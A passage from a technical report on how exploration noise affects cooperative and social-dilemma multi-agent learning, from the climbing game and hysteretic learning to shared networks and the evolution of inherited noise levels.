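| The agent's choice | Partner chooses a | Partner chooses b | Partner chooses c |
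|---|---|---|---|
| a | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| b | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| c | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Both agents do best by choosing a, but if one chooses b by mistake, the team loses 41 points. Choosing c is safe because the team then never scores below 0.

Suppose the partner already prefers a and explores ε-greedily. It then plays a with probability 1 − 2ε/3 and each of the others with probability ε/3. On average the agent earns

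choosing a: 11 × (1 − 2ε/3) − 30 × ε/3 = 11 − 52ε/3

choosing c: 5 × ε/3

Action a and the safe action have equal expected payoffs at an exploration rate of ε = 11/19, or about 0.58. The safe action looks better only above that rate, so once both agents prefer a, they can keep preferring it despite a lot of exploration.

They are unlikely to get that far. At the start of training both agents choose more or less at random, and against a random partner action a earns −6.33 on average, b earns −5.67 and c earns 1.67. Both therefore learn to prefer c. If they then explore less, the agent in the left column does better with b than with c once ε falls below 0.12, because b earns 6 when the partner plays c. The partner also switches to b at about 0.08, and the two settle there for a reward of 7. Neither agent has a reason to be the first to switch to a, because a is not the best choice at any exploration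 rate against a partner that prefers b or c.

*Lenient Learning in Independent-Learner Stochastic Cooperative Games* (Wei and Luke, 2016) calls this effect relative overgeneralisation. Agents prefer a worse joint plan because their own part of it does better when teammates act arbitrarily. Researchers first studied it in cooperative coevolution, where separate populations evolve the parts of a joint solution, so it can affect evolving teams as well as learning ones.

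Heavy penalties make the effect worse, but it can occur without them. In Wei and Luke's example, two agents get 10 if both choose *a*, nothing if only one does, and 5, 6 or 7 for the other combinations. Against a random partner, *a* earns 3.3 on average and the safest action earns 4.3.

The effect needs at least three actions. When two partners share a reward and each has only two actions, at least one of them earns more on average by playing its part of the best plan, even if the other acts at random. The other can then follow. Test games with two actions can therefore miss the effect.

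### More teammates, more noise

Matignon and colleagues describe a vicious circle that they call the alter-exploration problem. One agent explores, the others take its random move for a change of plan and adapt to it, and their adaptation then disturbs the first agent in turn. If each of n agents explores with probability ε, the probability that at least one of them is exploring is

1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ

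If each agent independently explores on 10% of its moves (ε = 0.1), the chance that at least one agent is exploring at any given step is 19% for two agents, 65% for ten and practically 100% for a hundred. To keep that chance at 10% in a team of 270, each agent could explore on only about one of every 2,600 moves and would learn very slowly.

With more teammates, the safe action also becomes the better choice at much lower exploration rates. Suppose action a gives 11 if every teammate also chooses it and −15 otherwise, while the safe action gives 0. Then a is better on average if all the teammates choose it together in more than 15/26 of rounds. With one teammate, this holds for exploration rates (ε) up to 0.63. The limit falls to 0.09 with nine teammates and 0.008 with 99.

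Matignon and colleagues saw a similar sudden drop in a multiplayer game with randomly varying rewards. Plain Q-learning found a best joint action in 98% of trials with three agents but only 6% with four.

Exploration during training can also make a team depend on some of its members acting randomly. In *Counterfactual Exploration for Improving Multiagent Learning*, Colby, Kharaghani and colleagues (2015) trained agents for 1,000 episodes at ε = 0.1, froze what they had learned, and then replaced some of them with agents that acted at random. The team did best when about 10% of its members acted randomly, and worse when none did. In *CLEANing the Reward*, HolmesParker, Taylor and colleagues (2014) also found that a team's performance fell when its members stopped exploring.

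Both studies used a task in which each agent contributes a number and the team's reward depends only on the total x:

reward = x × exp(−(x − μ)² / σ²)

In one of Colby and colleagues' settings, with μ = 200 and σ = 400, each agent in a team of 1,000 contributes between 0 and 9, and the best total is 400. At ε = 0.1, about 100 agents act randomly at any moment and together contribute about 450, which is already too much. The best the others can do is contribute nothing. If they learn this and exploration then stops, the total and the reward are both 0.

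### Exploring less, or in turns

Programmers usually deal with exploration noise by having agents explore a lot at first and less later. Matignon and colleagues tried this in the penalty game, where two agents receive 10 if both choose a or both choose c, −100 if one chooses a and the other c, 2 if both choose b, and 0 otherwise. The agents used softmax choice, with a temperature that started at 5,000 and shrank by a fixed factor every round. The researchers ran 1,000 trials of 3,000 rounds at each setting.

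| Share of the temperature kept each round | Trials that found a best joint action | Round in which the temperature falls to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0% | 59 |
| 99% | 62% | 618 |
| 99.5% | 84% | 1,240 |
| 99.7% | 97% | 2,068 |
| 99.8% | 73% | After the end |

The last column, which follows from the schedule, may explain why the results differ so much. A temperature of 10 is as large as the best reward, so agents choose fairly randomly until the temperature falls below that. With the fastest schedule they settled after about 60 rounds, before they had learned much, and with the slowest they still had not settled when the trial ended. Starting the temperature at 500 or 100 instead of 5,000 made almost no difference.

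So a good schedule can solve the penalty game, but it has to suit the task, and for some tasks no schedule may be good enough. In the climbing game, plain Q-learning reached the best joint action in only 16% of trials, even with the best schedule that Matignon and colleagues found. We would expect this from the averages above, since less exploration moves a pair from c to b and no further.

Matignon and colleagues also mention having all agents explore at the same time and choose greedily the rest of the time. This protects a plan the team has already found, because an agent following the plan never meets a partner that is exploring. It does little to help a team discover a fragile plan, because an agent that tries its part of the plan while exploring always meets a partner acting at random.

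Agents can also take turns to learn. In *MA2QL* (2022), all agents act but only one at a time updates its estimates. The learner's teammates follow fixed rules, and if they also stop exploring while they wait, their noise disappears. The method converges to a joint policy that no agent can improve by changing alone. *Best Possible Q-Learning* (2023) points out that when there are several such policies, the method may not reach the best one. In the climbing game without noise, if the first agent to wait plays c, its partner learns b, then the first agent learns b too, and they stay at 7. They reach 11 only if the first agent to wait happens to play a.

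### Forgiving bad outcomes

Generous tit-for-tat forgives some defections by cooperating on the next move. A learner can also be forgiving when it learns, by giving less weight to outcomes worse than it expected. If it tries action a and the team loses 30 points, a partner's random move may have caused the loss, and a may still be the right choice.

Distributed Q-learning, which Lauer and Riedmiller introduced in 2000, takes this to the extreme. An agent raises an estimate when an action turns out better than expected and never lowers it. If both agents happen to choose a in a single round, the estimate for a stays fixed at 11. Hysteretic Q-learning, by Matignon and colleagues, also lowers estimates, but at a rate β that is slower than the rate α at which it raises them.

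How much slower β has to be follows from the climbing game. Against a random partner, the estimate for a stops moving on average when

α × (11 − Q) = β × (Q + 30) + β × Q

The left side is how much the good outcome raises Q, and the right side is how much the two bad ones lower it. Solving for Q gives (11 − 30β/α) / (1 + 2β/α) for a, and the same calculation gives 5 / (1 + 2β/α) for c. So a looks better than c if β is less than a fifth of α. Matignon and colleagues set β to a tenth of α in several of their other experiments.

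Forgiveness works well until the rewards themselves are random. In a variant of the climbing game, two agents that both choose b receive either 14 or 0, with equal chances. The average is still 7, but an agent that remembers only the best outcome now rates b at 14, above the 11 for a. These are the shares of trials in which each method found the best joint action:

| Method | Fixed rewards | Random reward for b |
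|---|---|---|
| Plain Q-learning | 16% | Not tested |
| Distributed Q-learning | 100% | 7% |
| Hysteretic Q-learning | 100% | 82% |
| Recursive FMQ | 100% | 100% |

Recursive FMQ, also by Matignon and colleagues, tracks how often an action brings its best known reward. The agent relies on that best reward if it comes often and on the average reward if it comes rarely. The method applies only to games with a single situation. When all the rewards were random, it succeeded in 58% of trials, while hysteretic learning succeeded in none.

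Optimism also had a drawback in a grid world. Two predators on a 10 by 10 grid caught a prey when one stepped onto its cell while the other stood beside it. Both predators gained 10 points for a catch and lost 50 if they collided or if one attacked without support. They moved in the intended direction only 80% of the time, so they had to cope with action noise as well as exploration.

After training, Matignon and colleagues had the predators choose greedily. Distributed learners made about 25 catches per 1,000 steps and incurred 6.1 penalties, for a net loss of about 55 points. Hysteretic learners made about 40 catches and incurred 3.3 penalties, for a net gain of about 230. Plain Q-learners made the fewest catches but incurred the fewest penalties, 2.3.

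In lenient learning, an agent ignores most bad outcomes early in training, when its teammates mostly act at random. As it gains experience with an action, it counts more of the bad outcomes, until its estimate of the action's value is close to the true average. The idea is that early failures are weak evidence about an action, while later ones probably reflect how the environment works. Wei and Luke compared their version with several other methods, including plain and hysteretic Q-learning, and it ranked in the top group more often than any other.

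Researchers have since applied the principle to neural networks. *Optimistic Multi-Agent Policy Gradient* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) trains policies directly instead of estimating a value for each action. Such methods normally make an action less likely if it did worse than expected, but this one leaves that step out. It beat strong competing methods on 13 of 19 tasks, including joint cooking and simulated robots whose parts learn separately, and matched them on the rest. *Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) traces these methods back to distributed, hysteretic and lenient learning, and notes that they have lacked a common mathematical basis.

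### Making the random moves fit together

Forgiveness changes how agents interpret an outcome spoiled by another agent's exploration, but a team can also try to spoil fewer outcomes. In *Optimistic ε-Greedy Exploration for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) look at VDN and QMIX, two standard methods that combine the agents' separate estimates into one for the whole team but still use ordinary ε-greedy exploration.

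Zhang and colleagues give the example of a game in which two agents earn 8 if both choose the first of three actions, −12 if only one does, and 0 otherwise. QMIX estimated the value of the best joint action at −7.76. It gave the same estimate to all five combinations in which at least one agent chooses the first action. The true rewards for those combinations average −8. Researchers usually attribute this error to the structure of QMIX, which cannot represent a reward that falls when one agent changes its action alone but rises when both change together. Zhang and colleagues argue that exploration also contributes, because a network fits best the joint actions it is trained on most often.

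If both agents currently prefer another action and explore at ε = 0.1, each tries the first action in one move out of 30. Both try it together in one move out of 900, and exactly one of them tries it in 58 moves out of 900. The network therefore has 58 examples of failure for each success.

Zhang and colleagues address this problem by adding a second set of networks that record the highest reward each action has brought and, like distributed Q-learning, never lower their estimates. An agent uses these networks only to choose its exploratory moves, which it makes with probability ε, and otherwise follows its normal estimates. If the exploratory move were always the first action and each agent explored independently at ε = 0.1, there would be 18 failures for each success instead of 58. The gain is larger when ε is high, because the agents then explore at the same time more often. In tests that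 included predator and prey games and battles from the video game StarCraft, the method learned faster than VDN and QMIX and ended with better results.

Other recent methods address the same weakness in the estimates. WQMIX gives less weight to poor joint actions, but Zhang and colleagues found that this slowed early learning. ParetoAC assumes that teammates will respond as well as possible, which takes too much computation in large teams.

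*Counterfactual Conditional Likelihood Rewards for Multiagent Exploration* (2026) addresses a different problem, that several agents may waste effort by exploring the same things. It adds a reward for exploration that complements what teammates are doing. This may help a team find rare joint successes, but agents still have to learn from the results of their teammates' exploratory moves.

Agents that barely affect one another can avoid the problem by learning alone. In *A Separation Principle for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Pezzetti, Lanzetti and colleagues (2026) train a single vehicle to reach any destination, then calculate which vehicle should go where. In grid worlds, average travel times were 23–61% lower than with standard methods for training teams. The researchers do not measure how much of this reduction comes from having no teammates exploring during training.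 The approach would not work for the climbing game, where the outcome of every action depends on what the partner does.

### Exploring without acting

If the trouble comes from carrying out random moves, an agent could instead calculate what reward a move would have brought. HolmesParker, Agogino and Tumer proposed a reward based on this idea in *CLEAN Rewards for Improving Multiagent Coordination in the Presence of Exploration* (2013). CLEAN stands for Coordinated Learning without Exploratory Action Noise.

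In every round, all agents take the action they rate highest, and the team receives its reward G. Each agent then privately picks an alternative action and calculates what the team would have received if it alone had taken that action. Its CLEAN reward is the difference:

CLEAN reward = G(with the agent's alternative) − G(as played)

The agent uses this number to update its estimate for the alternative. A positive number means the team would have done better with the alternative. Since nobody has made a random move, exploration adds no noise to the comparison.

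In the task with a target total, HolmesParker and colleagues compared CLEAN rewards with the team's reward and with difference rewards, which compare the team's reward with what it would have been without the agent's contribution. Difference rewards filter out much of what the other agents do, but the agents still carry out their exploratory actions in the shared task. With 1,000 agents, the CLEAN team came close to the best possible result and did five times as well as the team with difference rewards.

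Malialis, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Feature Selection as a Multiagent Coordination Problem*, applied the idea to choosing genes for diagnosing cancer. Each of about 2,000 genes had an agent that decided whether to include it. The team's reward was the accuracy of the diagnosis, with a penalty if it used more than 10, 30 or 50 genes. At ε = 0.1, random choices alone would include about 100 genes. Of the three methods that searched by testing sets of genes directly, only CLEAN stayed within the limit.

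CLEAN rewards remove exploration noise completely, but agents can still get stuck in the climbing game because each considers only its own change. If both agents play c, the agent in the left column calculates that b would have brought 6 instead of 5 and switches. Its partner then calculates that b would bring 7 instead of 6 and switches too. They remain at 7 because a change to a by either agent alone would bring −30. The need to change together is a separate obstacle from exploration noise, and optimistic methods do more to address it.

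Agents also have to know how the team's reward depends on everyone's actions. That is easy if the reward is a computer program they can rerun, as with the genes, but a robot usually cannot calculate what would have happened if it had acted differently. Colby and colleagues therefore had each agent estimate the team's reward from its own action alone. For this, an agent needs only its own choice and the reward the team actually received, which is less than 1% of the information that exact CLEAN rewards require.

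With these estimates, a team of 1,000 agents with 15 possible contributions each reached 94% of the performance it achieved with exact CLEAN rewards, and clearly did better than with difference rewards. With 10 possible contributions each, it reached only 75% and did worse than with difference rewards.

Colby and colleagues attribute the reversal to how much damage exploration can do. The formula for the team's reward supports this. At ε = 0.1, random moves add about 450 to the total if agents have 10 options and 700 if they have 15. Even if the other agents contributed nothing, the team would get 98% of the best possible reward with 10 options but only 47% with 15. Removing the noise means relying on rough estimates, so it is worthwhile only when the noise does serious harm.

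Too many agents may also react at once. Suppose 20 out of 100 agents each calculate that switching would help, assuming the others stay as they are. If all 20 switch, the team can end up worse off. In teams of up to 5,000 agents, rough estimates sometimes worked better than exact ones, apparently because fewer agents switched at the same time.

### Nine hundred agents with one network

Many programmers give all agents a shared policy, so each agent's experience helps train the others. Weng and Lee studied how exploration affects such a population in a prisoner's dilemma. Each agent has its own payoff and can gain by exploiting another, but they all learn through the same network.

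The 900 agents occupy a lattice of 30 by 30 cells whose opposite edges join. At every step, each agent plays with its four neighbours and receives the average payoff. Two cooperators get 1 each, and two defectors get 0. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector gets 1 + D and the cooperator gets −D, where D ranges from 0.10 to 0.40. An agent therefore gets D more in the current round by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the neighbour does.

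The network's five binary inputs are the last moves of the agent and its four neighbours. A layer of 96 neurons connects these inputs to two outputs, the estimated values of cooperating and defecting. The network learns from a shared memory in which all agents store their experiences.

Weng and Lee varied the training temperature, which they summarise by its average over the first half of the cooling period, but always tested at a temperature of 0.10. They ran 30 random seeds per setting. Cooperation fell steadily as either the training temperature or D rose. At D = 0.25, cooperation stayed fairly high up to a training temperature of about 0.2 and then dropped sharply. Because the test conditions were identical, the difference must come from what the network had learned.

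The decline looks robust, since it also appeared on lattices of 1,600 and 2,500 agents, and with other network sizes, memory sizes, learning algorithms and weights on the future. The arrangement of neighbours mattered only in small-world networks, which add long-distance links and had little cooperation at every temperature. According to the paper's summary, random networks eliminate cooperation, but in the detailed results, random networks with four neighbours per agent behaved almost exactly like the lattice.

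Weng and Lee report the same decline in a further test, but the result is hard to interpret. They say the agents chose greedily, and describe this as setting the test temperature to 1. Under softmax choice, a temperature of 1 makes agents much more random than 0.10 does, so either the description is wrong or the agents were not choosing greedily.

Weng and Lee also measured the gap between the values of cooperating and defecting, at D = 0.25. The gap shrank towards zero as the training temperature rose, while the values themselves remained stable. They conclude that the network had settled on giving the two actions almost equal values, rather than failing to learn.

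Finally, they gave one version of the network the current temperature as an extra input, another a rough measure of training progress, and a third both. The temperature alone helped a little at low and medium exploration but hurt at high exploration. The progress measure alone helped a lot, but only within a narrow middle range. With both, cooperation rose slightly as exploration increased, instead of falling.

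### Is the shared network to blame?

Weng and Lee attribute the collapse to shared representation. One network has to serve agents in different circumstances and at different stages of training, and in their view exploration makes these demands conflict until the network can no longer distinguish cooperation from defection.

Limited network capacity is unlikely to explain the collapse. Five yes-or-no inputs allow only 32 situations, so a table of 64 numbers could hold every value the agents need, and 96 neurons are more than enough to represent it. In Weng and Lee's tests, larger networks increased cooperation at low exploration but did not prevent the collapse.

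The shrinking gap has a simpler explanation. In this game, cooperation is worthwhile only if neighbours respond to it later. The more randomly they act, the less they respond, and the future benefit of cooperating disappears, leaving only the immediate advantage of defecting, D. A network that had learned this correctly at D = 0.25 would show a small gap of 0.25 in favour of defection, and at the test temperature its agents would cooperate in about 8% of moves. A gap of zero would give 50% cooperation, so if cooperation collapses, the network must still assign the two actions different values. Separate learners lose cooperation in the same way. In Barfuss and Meylahn's experiments, pairs with no common network rarely cooperated at an exploration rate of 0.3.

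The extra signals support part of Weng and Lee's account. The same four cooperating neighbours may mean little while everyone acts at random and a lot once the population acts less randomly, and a network without an input that distinguishes the two periods has to average over them. But separate networks with the same five inputs would lack the same information. The missing information also doesn't explain why two signals worked so much better than one. The temperature falls in a straight line throughout training, so it already shows how far training has progressed, and a second signal adds almost no information. The scaling of the signals, or the values the network received during the test, may have mattered more.

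Weng and Lee tested the effect of sharing most directly by splitting the agents at random into ten groups of 90, each with its own network. They defined a collapse threshold as the highest D at which cooperation still exceeded a chosen level. As exploration increased, the threshold fell steadily when all agents shared one network, but with ten networks it fell at first, then levelled off and partly recovered.

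The cutoff for counting a population as cooperative was 0.55 for the single network and 0.15 for the ten, because the grouped agents cooperated far less to begin with. Weng and Lee argue that only the trends matter. At a test temperature of 0.10, however, agents that rate defection higher than cooperation by D still cooperate in more than 15% of moves when D is below 0.17. A grouped population whose agents had all learned to defect would therefore count as cooperative over part of the tested range. If heavy exploration also reduced D, the agents would cooperate at random more often, and the threshold would appear to recover.

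The level of 0.55 is also hard to interpret, since it is barely above the 0.5 that random choices would give. An average of 0.55 over 30 runs could mean that all the populations cooperated about half the time, or that about half of them cooperated and the rest defected.

Besides reducing sharing, splitting the network meant that each network learned from a tenth as many agents. Because the groups were random, about nine in ten neighbours also belonged to a different group. The low cooperation among grouped agents suggests that a shared network helps cooperation when exploration is low, perhaps because neighbours that follow the same rule change it together. A fairer comparison would give one network, ten networks and 900 separate networks the same amount of experience, and report how often their agents cooperate when acting greedily.

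## Would evolution keep the noise if it could remove it?

When a researcher fixes the noise level, noise stays in the population however much harm it does. If agents inherit their own noise levels, selection can remove noise, but only if an agent that becomes less noisy earns more than the others. A population can do better without noise even when no single agent gains by giving it up, and it can do worse without noise even when single agents do gain by giving it up.

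### Sensitivity to payoffs

In *Evolution of noisy learning in games* (Couto, Santos and Hilbe, 2026), players inherit how strongly they respond to payoffs. Two players repeat a game for many rounds. In each round, one of them compares its payoff with what its other action would have earned against the partner's current action. It then switches with a probability given by the Fermi rule, which other models use for copying. Here β, the inverse of a temperature, is the player's own sensitivity to payoffs. At β = 0 the player switches with probability 1/2, and at a very high β it switches only when the other action would have earned more. A bad choice, unlike a single slip, lasts until the player next reconsiders, so the partner has time to respond.

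A player's fitness is its average payoff over a long series of rounds with randomly drawn partners. In the simulations, populations of 10,000 or 20,000 players started with a sensitivity of β = 0, and children inherited their parent's sensitivity with occasional small mutations. Higher sensitivity carried no direct penalty, so saving effort cannot explain any noise that remained.

In the prisoner's dilemma, selection usually removes the noise. In a donation game with a benefit of 2 and a cost of 1, cooperating always lowers a player's own payoff by 1, so a player cooperates in 50% of rounds at a sensitivity of β = 0, 12% at β = 2 and 0.7% at β = 5. When a player with β = 5 meets one with β = 2, it earns 0.23 per round and its partner loses 0.11. Two completely random players would earn 0.5 each, and two very sensitive ones would earn almost nothing. The noise benefits the population because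 noisy players help their partners, but it lowers their own payoffs.

Couto and colleagues found that sensitivity rises without limit in most prisoner's dilemmas, while average payoffs fall. The exceptions are games with only a small temptation to defect on a cooperator. In these games, a player who sometimes cooperates makes its partner more likely to cooperate too, and the player can gain more from this than it gives up by cooperating.

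### How a less responsive player gains

In many snowdrift games, sensitivity stops rising. In one of Couto and colleagues' examples, each player earns 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one cooperates, the cooperator earns 0.1 and the defector earns 1.5. Each player earns the most by defecting while the other cooperates, but a player whose partner defects earns slightly more by cooperating.

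Suppose a noisy player with a sensitivity of 5 is cooperating while a sharp player with a sensitivity of 15 defects. The roles can reverse in two steps:

1. The noisy player reconsiders. Defecting would lower its payoff from 0.1 to 0, but the difference is so small that it switches anyway in 38% of cases. Both players now earn nothing.
2. The sharp player reconsiders. Cooperating would raise its payoff from 0 to 0.1, and it switches in 82% of cases.

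The noisy player now earns 1.5. Cooperating would lower its payoff by 0.5, so it makes that mistake in only 8% of cases. The sharp player could force the roles back by defecting, but it would lose 0.1 at first, so it does this in only 18% of cases. In the long run, the noisy player is the lone defector in 54% of rounds and the sharp player in 30%.

Max Planck Society's *When noisy decision-making becomes a strategic advantage* illustrates this with a shared office kitchen. Someone who cares little about the immediate benefit of a clean kitchen cleans less often, so those who care more end up doing the work. Nobody has to plan this, and the noisy player doesn't know that its partner will give in. It gains only because the partner responds.

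The model's formulas give these average payoffs in the same game:

| Player's own sensitivity | Partner's sensitivity is 5 | Partner's sensitivity is 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| 15 | 0.52 | 0.72 |

A player earns more with the lower, noisier sensitivity whichever partner it has, but two players with the higher sensitivity earn more than two with the lower. The choice between these two sensitivities is therefore a prisoner's dilemma in which being noisy is equivalent to defecting. Other pairs of values give different results. With sensitivities of 2 and 16, for example, each player does best with the value its partner doesn't have.

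When sensitivity evolved freely in this game, it rose from zero and settled at about 5.58. At that level, players earn 0.63 on average, slightly less than the 0.65 they would earn by acting completely at random and less than the 0.80 they would earn if they were all perfectly sensitive. But no player can earn more by changing its sensitivity alone. A player that raised its sensitivity to 16, for example, would cooperate more often and earn only 0.50.

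Whether noise persists depends on the payoffs. Sensitivity settles at a finite value if a player gains more by defecting against a cooperator than by cooperating with a defector, as in this example (0.5 against 0.1). It also does so if a lone cooperator earns more than a lone defector, so both players want to be the one who cooperates. Neither condition holds in the snowdrift game used at the start of this report (payoffs of 3, 4, 1 and 0), where both gains are 1, so sensitivity should rise without limit and the noise should disappear.

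### A population that splits in two

In some stag hunts, noisy and sensitive players can coexist. Suppose mutual cooperation pays 2 to each player and mutual defection pays 0, while a lone defector earns 1 and a lone cooperator loses 2. Two very sensitive players defect nearly all the time and earn about 0, because leaving mutual defection is riskier than leaving mutual cooperation. Two random players earn more, 0.25 each on average, even though their choices often don't match.

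A random player and a very sensitive one do better together than two random players or two very sensitive ones. The random player cooperates half the time, and its partner soon does the same. They match in three quarters of rounds, and each earns 0.625. A player therefore earns more by being sensitive when most others are random, and by being random when most others are sensitive. If players had to be one or the other, both types would earn an average of 0.39 when 62.5% of players were random.

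Couto and colleagues' simulated stag hunt developed in a similar way. Sensitivity first rose to about 3.01 in the whole population. Some players then became more sensitive and others less so, until one group acted mostly at random and the other responded closely to its partners. The split raised average payoffs, but it occurred only in games where defection is the better reply to a random partner. Where cooperation is the better reply, higher sensitivity leads to more cooperation, and selection keeps raising sensitivity.

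Finite sensitivities and splits also appeared in groups of three sharing a public good. Under each of four other learning rules, including two forms of reinforcement learning, sensitivity settled at a finite value in some games, though the exact outcome differed by rule. In all of these models, partners have time to adapt to each other before selection acts. A noisy player would have less chance to benefit if partners separated after a few moves.

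### Exploration among strangers and neighbours

An agent that explores gains no such advantage if nobody adapts to it. *Social Learning and the Exploration-Exploitation Tradeoff* (Mintz and Fu, 2023) models a large population whose members meet at random, each with a fixed probability of cooperating. Successful individuals spread by reproduction or imitation, and an inherited exploration rate determines how much the copies differ from the original.

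In their prisoner's dilemma, the payoffs are 3 for mutual cooperation, 4 for a lone defector, 1 for a lone cooperator and 2 for mutual defection. If a share x of all actions is cooperative, the average payoff is 2 + x. Exploration that raised cooperation from zero to one half would therefore raise the average from 2 to 2.5. But defecting always earns 1 more than cooperating, so a lineage that explores more produces more cooperators and grows more slowly. As a result, only lineages with lower exploration rates could invade.

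Selection usually lowered exploration in the snowdrift game and the stag hunt as well. It became neutral when the population reached a mix of strategies that all earned the same. Mintz and Fu suspect that two-player games with two actions cannot select for high exploration rates. A slowly changing environment can favour an intermediate rate, because lineages that explore benefit from repeatedly finding the new best behaviour.

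Neighbourhoods can bring the individual's interests closer to the population's. In *Selection of noise level in strategy adoption for spatial social dilemmas*, Szolnoki, Vukov and Szabó (2009) placed simple cooperators and defectors on lattices where each player had four neighbours. Players could copy a successful neighbour's strategy, noise level, or both. The noise level determined how often a player copied someone who earned less.

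In the prisoner's dilemma, a single noise level eventually took over, close to the level that gives the most cooperation when all players share it. On a lattice of linked triangles, with a defector earning 1.1 from a cooperator, noise levels below 0.038 evolved towards zero and higher ones towards 0.212. When the population started with levels across the whole range, 0.212 took over. In the stag hunt, selection favoured lower noise, which also gave more cooperation.

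A likely reason is that a player's noise level affects its own surroundings. If a noise level helps clusters of cooperators survive, players with that level have more cooperative neighbours and earn more. In a well-mixed population, everyone would share this benefit. The effect disappeared when cooperators died out, because all players then earned nothing and noise levels spread by chance.

### Societies caught in punishment

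Evolution can also fail to remove noise that harms almost everybody. In the simulation by Anagnou and colleagues, agents eat from a common resource and can punish those who take too much. Three inherited traits determine how much an agent tries to eat per round, how much it tolerates others eating, and how harshly it punishes. In noisy societies, agents also inherit a noise level for each trait, which is the standard deviation of a random number that the program adds to the trait whenever the agent uses it.

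Each society starts with 1,000 units of food and 100 agents, each with 10 units of energy. Every round adds 100 units of food. The agents act in random order, and each can observe what the ten agents before it ate. A punishment of strength S takes S units of energy from the victim and 0.1 × S from the punisher. Agents use 0.01 units of energy per round to stay alive. They die if their energy falls below zero, and they reproduce if it rises above 10 units, sharing it equally with the child.

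Societies without noise punished heavily at first, then settled on similar eating habits and mostly stopped punishing. Noisy societies often kept punishing even though food was plentiful. The noise did not evolve away, even though noisy societies in the original runs had populations of around 20, compared with thousands in those without noise.

The researchers later discovered that mutation had been setting traits to their maximum of 1 instead of changing them slightly. They fixed this error and ran 100 societies of each type for 10,000 rounds. Noisy societies were still smaller and punished more, but they were no longer more selfish, since their agents tried to eat about as much as those in societies without noise. Noise levels now stayed roughly constant. Some had risen in the original runs, probably because every mutation of a noise level had raised it to the maximum.

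Anagnou and colleagues suggest that selection did not reduce the noise because an agent gains little by becoming predictable while the others remain noisy. Suppose an agent always eats 0.3 units, and ten others judge it with an average tolerance of 0.6 and a noise level of 0.3. On average, 1.6 of them punish it each round. At a punishment strength of 0.5, it loses 0.8 units, more than it eats. If its own eating also had a noise level of 0.3, it would receive 2.4 punishments per round. Removing its own noise therefore saves it 0.8 punishments per round, half of what it would save if the judges had no noise.

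Much of the harm also falls on others. A noisy judge in this example loses about 0.08 units per round through its mistaken punishments, while its victims lose 0.8. Noise in the strength of punishment should make almost no difference to the punisher, because it loses the same amount on average.

These figures explain why selection against noise would be weak, but not why it would be absent, since the steadier agent still does better. Chance may account for the rest, because in a population of 20, luck in who dies or reproduces can easily outweigh a small advantage. There may also have been weak selection against noise in the corrected runs. Noise levels started at an average of 0.25, and mutation alone should have moved them towards 0.5, the middle of the permitted range. Selection might have cancelled this rise.

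Noise in eating did fall in the corrected societies that grew beyond 1,000 agents. Anagnou and colleagues attribute this to drift, because they picked out these societies after the runs had ended. They suggest that noise might disappear if whole societies competed, since the steadier ones grow much larger. Noise may also help individuals avoid punishment, but they did not test this. Placing one steady agent in a noisy society, and one noisy agent in a steady society, would show which has the advantage.

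### Exploration settings that learners inherit

Learning agents can inherit a temperature too. In their later public goods model, Mintz and Fu calculated how the temperature of Q-learners would evolve in groups of three. It rose, fell or settled at an intermediate value, depending on how the reward grew with the number of contributors. From these cases, they conjecture that temperature rises when the maximum reward is large enough and two contributors already produce a big enough share of it. As in the snowdrift game, an unreliable contributor can benefit if the others make up for it.

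In larger systems, programmers often let exploration settings evolve through population-based training. In *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (2017), weak agents copy the network weights and settings of stronger ones. A setting can therefore spread because it came with good weights, even if it did little to produce them.

In *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2019) applied this method to 50 agents that played in groups of five. In one game, agents had to leave an apple field to clean polluted water, or no apples would grow. In the other, they had to avoid picking apples so fast that the supply ran out. One inherited setting, the entropy cost, rewarded agents for keeping their choices random, and mutations raised or lowered it by 20%.

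Selection acted on each agent's own score, and the groups did badly. They collected almost nothing in the cleaning game and about 400 apples in the other, as many as they would get by picking as fast as possible. Wang and colleagues report these scores but not the evolved entropy costs, so the experiment shows only that evolving this exploration setting was not enough to produce cooperation.

Even when a population does well with evolving noise, the noise may not be the reason. *Self-Organization to the Edge of Ergodicity Breaking in a Complex Adaptive System* (Lesmana, Feng and colleagues, 2026) simulated 256 learners with individual temperatures. Each pair shared its gains and losses equally, so there was no social dilemma. At every step, a newcomer with no experience and a random temperature replaced the least successful agent. The population earned more than it did at any fixed temperature.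 But when Lesmana and colleagues gave learners the evolved temperatures and stopped replacing agents, those learners earned less than learners at the best single temperature. The gain came from continually replacing the worst agent, much as newcomers helped in the river world.

Wang and colleagues did get their agents to cooperate by adding a small network that they selected by the group's total score. All five players in a group shared the same network, which added a reward based on how well each of them was doing. The agents then did well in both games, although their policies and entropy costs were still selected by individual scores. Selecting the entropy costs by the group's score as well would test whether a population keeps more noise when the noise has to benefit the group.
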